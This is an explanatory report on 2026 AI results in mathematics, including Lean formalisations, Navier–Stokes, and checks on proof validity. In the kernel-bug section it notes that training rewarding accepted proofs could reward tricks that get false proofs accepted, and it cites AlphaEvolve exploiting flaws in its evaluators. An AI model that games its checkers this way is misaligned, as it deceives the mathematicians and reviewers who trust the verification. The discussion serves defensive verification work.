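Anthropic's 13 million lines formalise a proof that mathematicians had already accepted. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise the proof since 2024, and people expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof in 11 days that August, writing about six billion tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people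 wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents followed a published, simplified account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects.

Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research lab DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform records which other statements each statement's proof depends on.

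Suppose the goal is to prove that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always a multiple of 6. One agent can prove that the product is even, another that it is a multiple of 3, and a third that any multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6. None of them has to wait for the others or keep track of the whole project. The graph of dependencies between theorems can't contain a loop, because a theorem would then depend on itself.

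When agents divide the work this way, a false statement can waste hours of other agents' work. If an agent had posted "the product is a multiple of 4", which fails when n is 1, others could have tried to prove it or build on it. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so that agents could find and reuse it.

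The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same work. According to The Next Web, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalisation can now do. Since Claude had a human proof to follow, the result isn't evidence that AI can solve open problems. It does strengthen the premise about translation, the weakest part of Szegedy's 2020 argument. However, experts had spent three decades explaining Wiles's proof, and a new proof with large gaps would be harder to translate.

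Smaller projects may not need a laboratory's budget. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The Stacks Project

In November the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that, by the company's count, the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave them a loose hierarchy of tasks and let them find work they could do in parallel.

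The Stacks formalisation is only slightly longer than the Fermat proof, but it is much harder for people to vet. In the Fermat proof, only the final statement has to mean what mathematicians think it means, and that statement is about whole numbers and powers. If an agent had defined some advanced concept wrongly but still reached the theorem by valid steps, the theorem would still be true. But Axiom wants other people and agents to build on any part of its library, so every definition and theorem in it has to mean what the original means, which the kernel can't check.

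### Is the statement right?

In a post on his Xena Project blog on 12 November 2026, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about a proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid in Lean's logic. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them to Alpöge's proof, and the answer to all four was yes.

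A small slip can make a formal statement wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that a certain procedure eventually reaches 1 from every positive whole number. The procedure repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2025 somebody posted a supposed proof in Lean, and Aaron Liu pointed out in a discussion on the Lean forum that its statement did not exclude 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the procedure never reaches 1 from there. With that faulty statement, someone could write a short, valid Lean proof that the "Collatz conjecture" is false.

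The kernel can't catch this mistake, so people have to read the statement. This is easier when the statement is short and uses only Mathlib's definitions, which experts have already examined. Alpöge proved the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but experts can still disagree about whether the proved statement is the one the problem asks for. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, exists mathematically, which is part of a Millennium Prize Problem. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The problem's official description accepts weak existence only if the solver also proves further properties.

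### Does the code compile?

Suppose a Lean project has two files, Main and Fermat, and the supposed proof in Fermat contains an error. If Main does not import Fermat, the command that compiles the project may skip Fermat and report success.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* calls for a complete project instead of a single file. The project must compile without errors, and the compilation must include the file with the main theorem. Other people can then compile the project on their own computers.

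### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem can look right even if an earlier line has changed its meaning. For example, a file could define a "prime" as any whole number greater than 0 and, much later, state the theorem that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof is trivial, because n is 1 + (n − 1). The kernel would accept it, and anyone who read only the theorem would think the file proves Goldbach's conjecture. A reader would notice the false definition in a file of ten lines but would probably miss it in a file of ten million.

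A tool called comparator prevents this. A person first writes the correct statement in a short, trusted file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, comparator then compiles the submitted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage. It exports the proof as plain data, replays it through the kernel, and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement. The fake Goldbach theorem would fail because its definition of "prime" differs from Mathlib's. Comparator doesn't check whether the trusted statement itself is right, so someone has to do that separately.

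### Is the proof valid?

The following code appears to prove Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := by sorry

theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd one_eq_two (by decide)
```

The first theorem is false, and "sorry" is a placeholder for its proof. The second uses "absurd", which derives any conclusion from a statement and its negation. Lean's editor puts blue ticks beside a theorem when the kernel accepts its proof. It would put them beside "fermat", because the ticks don't account for gaps in earlier theorems. Lean's command for listing axioms would reveal the gap, since Lean treats "sorry" as an extra axiom.

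An invalid proof can also pass in less obvious ways. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug in a text-splitting function outside the kernel. Such bugs can matter because Lean allows a proof to rely on the output of compiled code. The proof's list of axioms shows when it has done so. Another tool, lean4checker, rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, in case a program added a theorem without having it checked.

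The kernel could also be wrong. *Lean*, a set of slides, uses the example of proving that 3 is odd by finding a number k with 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, which gives 5. If a bug made the kernel skip comparing the result with 3, it would also accept k = 2. An independent checker would probably catch this error, but running the same kernel again would not. Anthropic used one such checker, nanoda, which is written in Rust, along with comparator on the Fermat proof.

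Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those guarantees assume that set theory is sound, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that both Lean and nanoda, a separate proof checker, accepted it. The proof was wrong and depended on a bug in Lean's kernel.

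The bug affected how the kernel checked nested definitions, such as that of a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. In some unusual cases the kernel left part of the definition unchecked, so an invalid one could get through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Since every statement follows from "False", the bug made it possible to "prove" the Collatz conjecture as well as disprove it. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report on 28 July, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

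Comparator did not prevent the error because it used the same faulty kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug, but *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against someone who deliberately looks for a weakness in each.

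The bug is not evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture. It also gives little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, because exploiting it took code designed to trick the kernel, and people can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. But it weakens the case for trusting a proof that an AI system wrote, nobody read, and only one kernel checked. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This precaution is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward tricks that get false proofs accepted. AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in its evaluators for a similar reason.

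AI can also help find kernel bugs before someone exploits them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding another one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not affect comparator. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a further bug that was still in the official kernel in version 4.33.0. Rechecking the exported proof with an affected kernel repeated the mistake.

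### A Lean proof that did not match its paper

A Lean proof can pass all four of Buzzard's tests and still differ from the proof in the paper published with it. Suppose a paper's proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 pairs 1 with n, 2 with n − 1 and so on, so that each pair adds up to n + 1. This works when n is even, but when n is odd the middle number has no partner, and the paper doesn't cover that case. A Lean proof of the same formula by induction would be valid, but the paper would still have a gap.

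OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately represents a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

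If Hansen is right about the Lean code, the Lean check gives no assurance about the argument in the paper, though his finding doesn't undermine the claim that OpenAI's model solved the problem. The paper could have an error that the Lean proof avoids, so mathematicians who want to learn from the paper's argument have to check it themselves.

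## September and October 2026: Navier-Stokes and hundreds of other results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers and weather forecasters use them regularly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had settled the problem. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI followed with hundreds of other results on 6 October and three more on 26 October.

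### The equations and the four versions of the problem

Let u be the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and p its pressure. If the fluid can't be compressed and its density is 1, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇ · u = 0.

The upper equation is Newton's second law for a tiny piece of fluid, with the piece's acceleration on the left. Its velocity can change because the flow at that place is changing (∂u/∂t), or because the piece moves to a place where the flow is different. The terms on the right are the causes of the acceleration, which are differences in pressure, friction with the surrounding fluid (ν is the viscosity), and an outside force f, such as the push of a propeller. The lower equation requires that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out.

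In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in finite time (a singularity, or blowup). A real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

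- **A.** With no outside force, every smooth starting flow in infinite space stays smooth forever.
- **B.** The same is true of flows that repeat in every direction, like a three-dimensional wallpaper pattern.
- **C.** In infinite space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with finite energy lasts forever.
- **D.** There is a similar breakdown for repeating flows.

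OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force sets it moving. This doesn't refute A, because A allows no external force. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points out that the better-known question is still open: whether a fluid with no external force acting on it always flows smoothly.

### How a fluid with finite energy could blow up

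Finite energy doesn't rule out infinite speed. Suppose a swirl becomes half as wide and twice as fast. Its volume falls to an eighth, while the energy in each unit of volume quadruples, so its total energy is halved. The swirl could therefore keep shrinking and speeding up without running out of energy. Each stage would take a quarter as long as the one before, because the fluid has half as far to go at twice the speed. If the first stage takes one second, all the stages together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times. Friction doesn't necessarily prevent this, because at each stage it grows by the same factor as the acceleration.

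The arithmetic shows only that a blowup is conceivable. *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (Tao, 2014) constructs a modified version of the equations that conserves energy in the same way and obeys nearly all the standard estimates, and proves that it can blow up. Any proof of A would therefore need to use some finer feature of the real equations.

Statement C seems to allow an easy trick. One can write down any flow that blows up and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

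f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

This force will usually become infinite too, but the problem requires it to stay smooth. A solution therefore needs a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth. OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, with this kind of cancellation.

Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, did much of the groundwork. By 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Their flow is an infinite series of layers. Tao (2026) explained in a post on 8 September that each layer adds a small, finely rippled correction to the existing flow. The existing flow amplifies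 the ripples exponentially, while the ripples have almost no effect on it. The ripples come to dominate the flow just in time for the next, finer layer. Although each layer needs only a smooth force, the total force in their proof was rough.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic removed this defect. With a lot of help from language models, they proved that the three-dimensional Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force and checked the proof in Lean. Tao called the result "a remarkable achievement". Buckmaster and Alpöge published the proof on the night of 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

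### The 88-hour run

OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they decided to try it on all the open ones and a few other hard problems. The agents worked in groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

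The agents also tried some problems that OpenAI considered easier. One was whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, and nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can. This surprised the researchers, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to pick out the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received ideas this way. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers' role to that of a bumblebee.

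That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

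The agents solved the problem with some human direction. OpenAI doesn't report that its researchers contributed any mathematics, but they chose the problem, noticed that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes look promising, moved the agents to it and arranged for the groups to share ideas. A program could probably have made most of these decisions. The run is also weak evidence of how often such an effort succeeds. The agents started on every open Millennium problem, and the September announcement included a solution to only one.

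### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour was wrong, because they had not solved a Millennium problem, but they believed they had proved a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Lean had accepted their Euler proof on 22 August, and they had planned to spend longer making it readable, but they published early when they heard that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

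The pair had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the new model on those sessions. By his account, the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not immediately answer the question about training. He was also suspicious because OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, which hardly anyone else was working on. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

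OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Awan reports that the company's own investigation later ruled out any influence, even through training, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex over the previous two months. Those months should include August, when the pair finished their Euler proof, but not the period when they wrote their earlier drafts.

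OpenAI didn't need a leak to find the version with a force, because that version is in the official problem statement and the company had assigned groups to all four versions. Its Euler proof is also for the case with no force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved. But the rumour seems to have mattered, because it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on these problems that week, and researchers have more reason to keep trying when they believe a problem has just been solved.

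OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, but presents the Euler proof without a force and the Navier–Stokes proof as its own. It says it does not intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster says OpenAI also offered to let him write the paper on its Navier–Stokes proof, and he refused. Fefferman, who was "thrilled" by the solution, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

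Experts' confidence in OpenAI's solution rests mostly on its Lean proof. Hansen thinks this proof is a solution even though it doesn't match the accompanying paper. A blowup with no outside force would be a stronger result, because it would refute statement A. Buckmaster has continued to work in the area, and by 20 November he had opened a public code repository, *navier-stokes*.

### The release of 6 October

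Four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI sorted these documents, which do not each solve a separate problem, into 372 families. A family can include a main result and its supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* counts 377 new results in the manuscripts. Three withdrawals later reduced the number of manuscripts to 719, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

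OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and said it would keep adding more. It warned that proofs it had not formalised could contain errors, and none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. The company publishes corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones available.

Outside experts have confirmed far fewer results than OpenAI released. The company had consulted a new independent advisory group of mathematicians, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, about how to publish the results. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group did not endorse them.

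Unlike most such announcements, this one gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000. The 372 families correspond to about 9% of that number. This only approximates a success rate, because one family can cover several problems, some families only improve on an earlier result, and OpenAI left out results it considered too minor. The rate also depends on how hard the problems were. Still, a system that makes real progress on even one open problem in twenty would be useful to a mathematician, especially when it needs so little computing time. OpenAI says an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

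OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. If so, these results are better evidence than Navier–Stokes that AI can solve open problems without direction, though people still chose the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts the model made or what was in the prompt.

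One of the claimed results concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Before October, the best known method took about n^2.37 steps, and OpenAI's takes about n^2.25. When n is 10,000, these formulas give about a trillion, three billion and one billion steps. However, they leave out constant factors that can be enormous, and thezvi's newsletter reports that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. No method can do better than n², because the answer has n² entries.

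Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science. It concerns a long list of conditions, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is roughly that it is as hard as any problem in NP to tell whether some choice of values satisfies nearly all the conditions or no choice satisfies more than a small fraction of them. The problem had already received much attention. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

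### The quasi-Riemann result

The result that attracted the most attention is about how evenly the primes are spread. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so about one in 14 is prime near a million. Adding up these proportions predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498.

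In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum settles on a finite value only when s is large enough, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The function contains information about primes because the sum also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime p.

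A zero of the function is a number s = β + iγ for which ζ(s) = 0. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the height of the wave grows roughly like x^β, so the zeros with the largest β cause the largest errors. Apart from the "trivial" zeros, which barely affect the error, all the zeros have β between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that β = 1/2 for all of these, which would keep the error close to the square root of x.

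Mathematicians had never proved that β stays below any fixed number less than 1. They could exclude zeros from a region beside the line β = 1, but this region keeps narrowing as γ increases. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has β above 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, an exponent of 7/8 limits the error in predicting that number to about 10³⁵, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰. The new bound is much weaker than Riemann's, but Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said a human who proved it would get an instant Fields Medal.

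The result is "generalised" because it also covers relatives of the zeta function called L-functions, which number theorists use to sort primes into groups. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Below 1,000, there are 40 that end in 1, 42 in 3, 46 in 7 and 38 in 9. One L-function for studying these endings is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s − 1/7^s + 1/9^s + 1/11^s − 1/13^s − 1/17^s + 1/19^s + …

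Numbers ending in 1 or 9 get a plus sign, numbers ending in 3 or 7 get a minus sign, and the rest don't appear. The zeros of this function determine how unevenly the primes can be split between the two pairs of endings. Similar functions exist for the remainders after division by any whole number q, and the generalised result also keeps their zeros away from β = 1.

OpenAI usually gave the model a single prompt, but this result was one of the exceptions, and people edited the paper on the zeta function to make it more readable. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what the model does without help than most others in the release.

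### Landau–Siegel zeros

A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero of an L-function at an ordinary number β extremely close to 1, with no imaginary part. To see what one would do, suppose that the L-function for last digits had such a zero. The number of primes up to x that end in 1 would then be roughly

(x − x^β) / (4 ln x),

and the same would hold for those ending in 9. For 3 and 7 the minus sign would be a plus. If β were 0.9999 and x were 10¹⁰⁰, x^β would be about 98% of x. Hardly any primes up to x would end in 1 or 9, and nearly twice as many as expected would end in 3 or 7. The counts would even out only for far larger x. As Andrew Granville puts it in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "something crazy happens".

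Nothing like this happens with last digits, and mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no such zero. But they couldn't rule one out for every q. The generalised quasi-Riemann result does rule them all out, because zeros that close to 1 would lie in the strip where it allows none. OpenAI's release also included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Several mathematicians have since posted shorter versions of that proof, which makes it one of the better-checked results in the release.

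If Landau–Siegel zeros had existed, mathematicians could have used them to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. "It's all moot now," said Granville. He found this proof more emotional in some ways than the quasi-Riemann one because it was the problem he had really tried to solve. He and others had worked on it for decades, so lack of effort doesn't explain why it stayed open so long.

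### Kakeya in every dimension

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematics result settles the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a 1917 question about how small an area a needle can sweep over while turning to point in every direction. Abram Besicovitch soon found that a flat shape can contain a needle pointing in each direction and still have zero area.

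The modern conjecture replaces the needles with thin tubes. Each tube has length 1 and width δ, with one tube for every direction in n-dimensional space, and the tubes are placed to overlap as much as possible. If their total volume shrinks like δ^(n−d) as the tubes get thinner, d is the Minkowski dimension of the arrangement. The conjecture is that d always equals n. If d could be 2.5 in three dimensions, making the tubes 100 times thinner could reduce the volume by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. Under the conjecture, the volume may still shrink to zero, but only more slowly than any fixed positive power of δ.

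Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the Kakeya conjecture holds in two dimensions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in early 2025, which Nets Katz called "a once-in-a-century kind of result" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). OpenAI's October release included a proof for four dimensions, and less than three weeks later the company claimed a proof for every dimension.

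It did so by proving a stronger result, Sogge's local smoothing conjecture. Waves can focus sharply at a single moment, and the conjecture limits how strongly they can focus on average over a period of time. Enter.co explains that a proof in every dimension also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI published the model's proof so that experts could begin to check it.

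### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The computer science result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem whose input is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each with at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every condition.

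With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so a program that tries them all takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods are much faster, but all the earlier ones still took about 2^(δn) steps in the hardest cases, for some fixed δ > 0. The hypothesis is that there is some δ > 0 for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem within 2^(δn) steps. Refuting it requires methods that, for every δ > 0, take fewer than 2^(δn) steps when n is large. Computer scientists call this subexponential time.

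OpenAI's algorithm does more than the refutation requires. It counts how many choices satisfy all the conditions, and it works for conditions with any fixed number of variables, not only three.

Other problems would become easier too, such as deciding whether three colours are enough for a map with n countries. Each country gets three variables, one for each colour. Every country must be red, green or blue, and two neighbours cannot both be red, both be green or both be blue. This turns the question into a 3-SAT problem with 3n variables, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for three-colouring. Researchers have often assumed the hypothesis to prove that a problem has no fast algorithm. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers have assumed it, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Their proofs would still be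 valid but would no longer show that those problems are hard.

It wouldn't follow that P = NP, because that would require a polynomial-time algorithm, and a subexponential one can take much longer. For a million variables, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, while one that took n¹⁰ steps would need only 10⁶⁰. If P = NP, though, the hypothesis must be false.

OpenAI says its model found the disproof on 16 October and the Lean check was finished the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but still refutes the hypothesis. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its own disproof, also with Lean files. It said an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on the same day, without human input. Impagliazzo said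 the coincidence was a complete shock. If the companies worked independently, the result is much less likely to be wrong, since both would have had to make an error.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise a review of OpenAI's proof. They wrote that their involvement should not count as certification. When the results came out, nobody had read all the material. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected the proof to survive but pointed out that people still had to compare the Lean statement with the claim in the paper. Neither algorithm makes existing software faster. Williams asked early on whether the result threatened encryption, and OpenAI told him it was reasonably confident it did not.

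### Yang–Mills theory without the mass gap

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but physicists obtain them by approximation. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense without approximations and that it has a "mass gap".

One approach to proving existence is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of evenly spaced points. On a finite grid, every prediction is an ordinary, though enormous, calculation. As the spacing shrinks towards zero, some quantities grow without limit unless one keeps adjusting the strength of the force. A proof must then show that the adjusted predictions approach definite values, and that those values obey the basic rules of quantum theory and relativity.

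In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, later at Rutgers, developed a way to control this process. He averaged the fields over small blocks of the grid to get a coarser grid, and repeated this many times, proving that the errors stayed under control. OpenAI's proof builds on his techniques. Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme but found it very complicated. He told Mint that with "ten Balabans" the programme would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the model succeeded by completing a huge amount of difficult work on a known plan, rather than by finding a surprising idea like the unit distance construction.

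OpenAI asked five physicists, David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, to assess the result. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, expresses the first part of the problem. In Buzzard's terms, they answered whether the statement is right. They did not certify the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they "do not claim to fully understand" and had not yet published. Experts can still disagree about the statement, and Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The day before the October announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not appoint their own reviewers in this way, because it gives some experts access before others.

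The mass gap is the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. This means there is a fixed Δ > 0 such that every state other than empty space has at least Δ more energy than empty space. A proof might help explain why quarks always bind together into larger particles such as protons.

OpenAI's result doesn't help with the mass gap. Existence depends mainly on what happens at very short distances, where the strong force becomes weak and a method like Balaban's can keep the errors small. The mass gap depends on what happens at long distances, where the force is strong and small errors grow. Witten knows of nothing like Balaban's work for long distances that a model could build on. He guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish," that a proof is "pretty far off".

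## November and December 2026: The Riemann hypothesis and results in cryptography

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as Lean files, without a paper explaining it, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the Riemann news overshadowed another announcement made on 20 November, a Navier–Stokes solution by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that was stronger than OpenAI's.

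### What the hypothesis gives

The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero β + iγ of the zeta function has β = 1/2. If it is true, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x stays close to √x. The zeros cannot all have β below 1/2, because they come in pairs. A zero with β = 0.4, for example, would be paired with one with β = 0.6, which would cause a larger error. The hypothesis therefore means that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

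Write P(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for the usual estimate, which adds up the proportions 1/ln t for all t up to x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards.

For x = 10¹⁰, √x is 100,000 and ln x is about 23.03, so the right-hand side is about 91,600. The estimate li(x) is about 455,055,600. The number of primes below ten billion must therefore be between about 454,964,000 and 455,147,000. Computers have counted 455,052,511, so the actual error is about 3,100. For the first trillion numbers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the error is 38,262, while the formula's limit is about 1.1 million.

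The formula is more useful for numbers too large for anyone to count to. There are about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and the error can't exceed about 9 × 10⁵⁰, so roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate must be right. Before November this limit on the error was only a conjecture, although computers had confirmed the hypothesis for more than ten trillion zeros.

### From 6 October to 16 November

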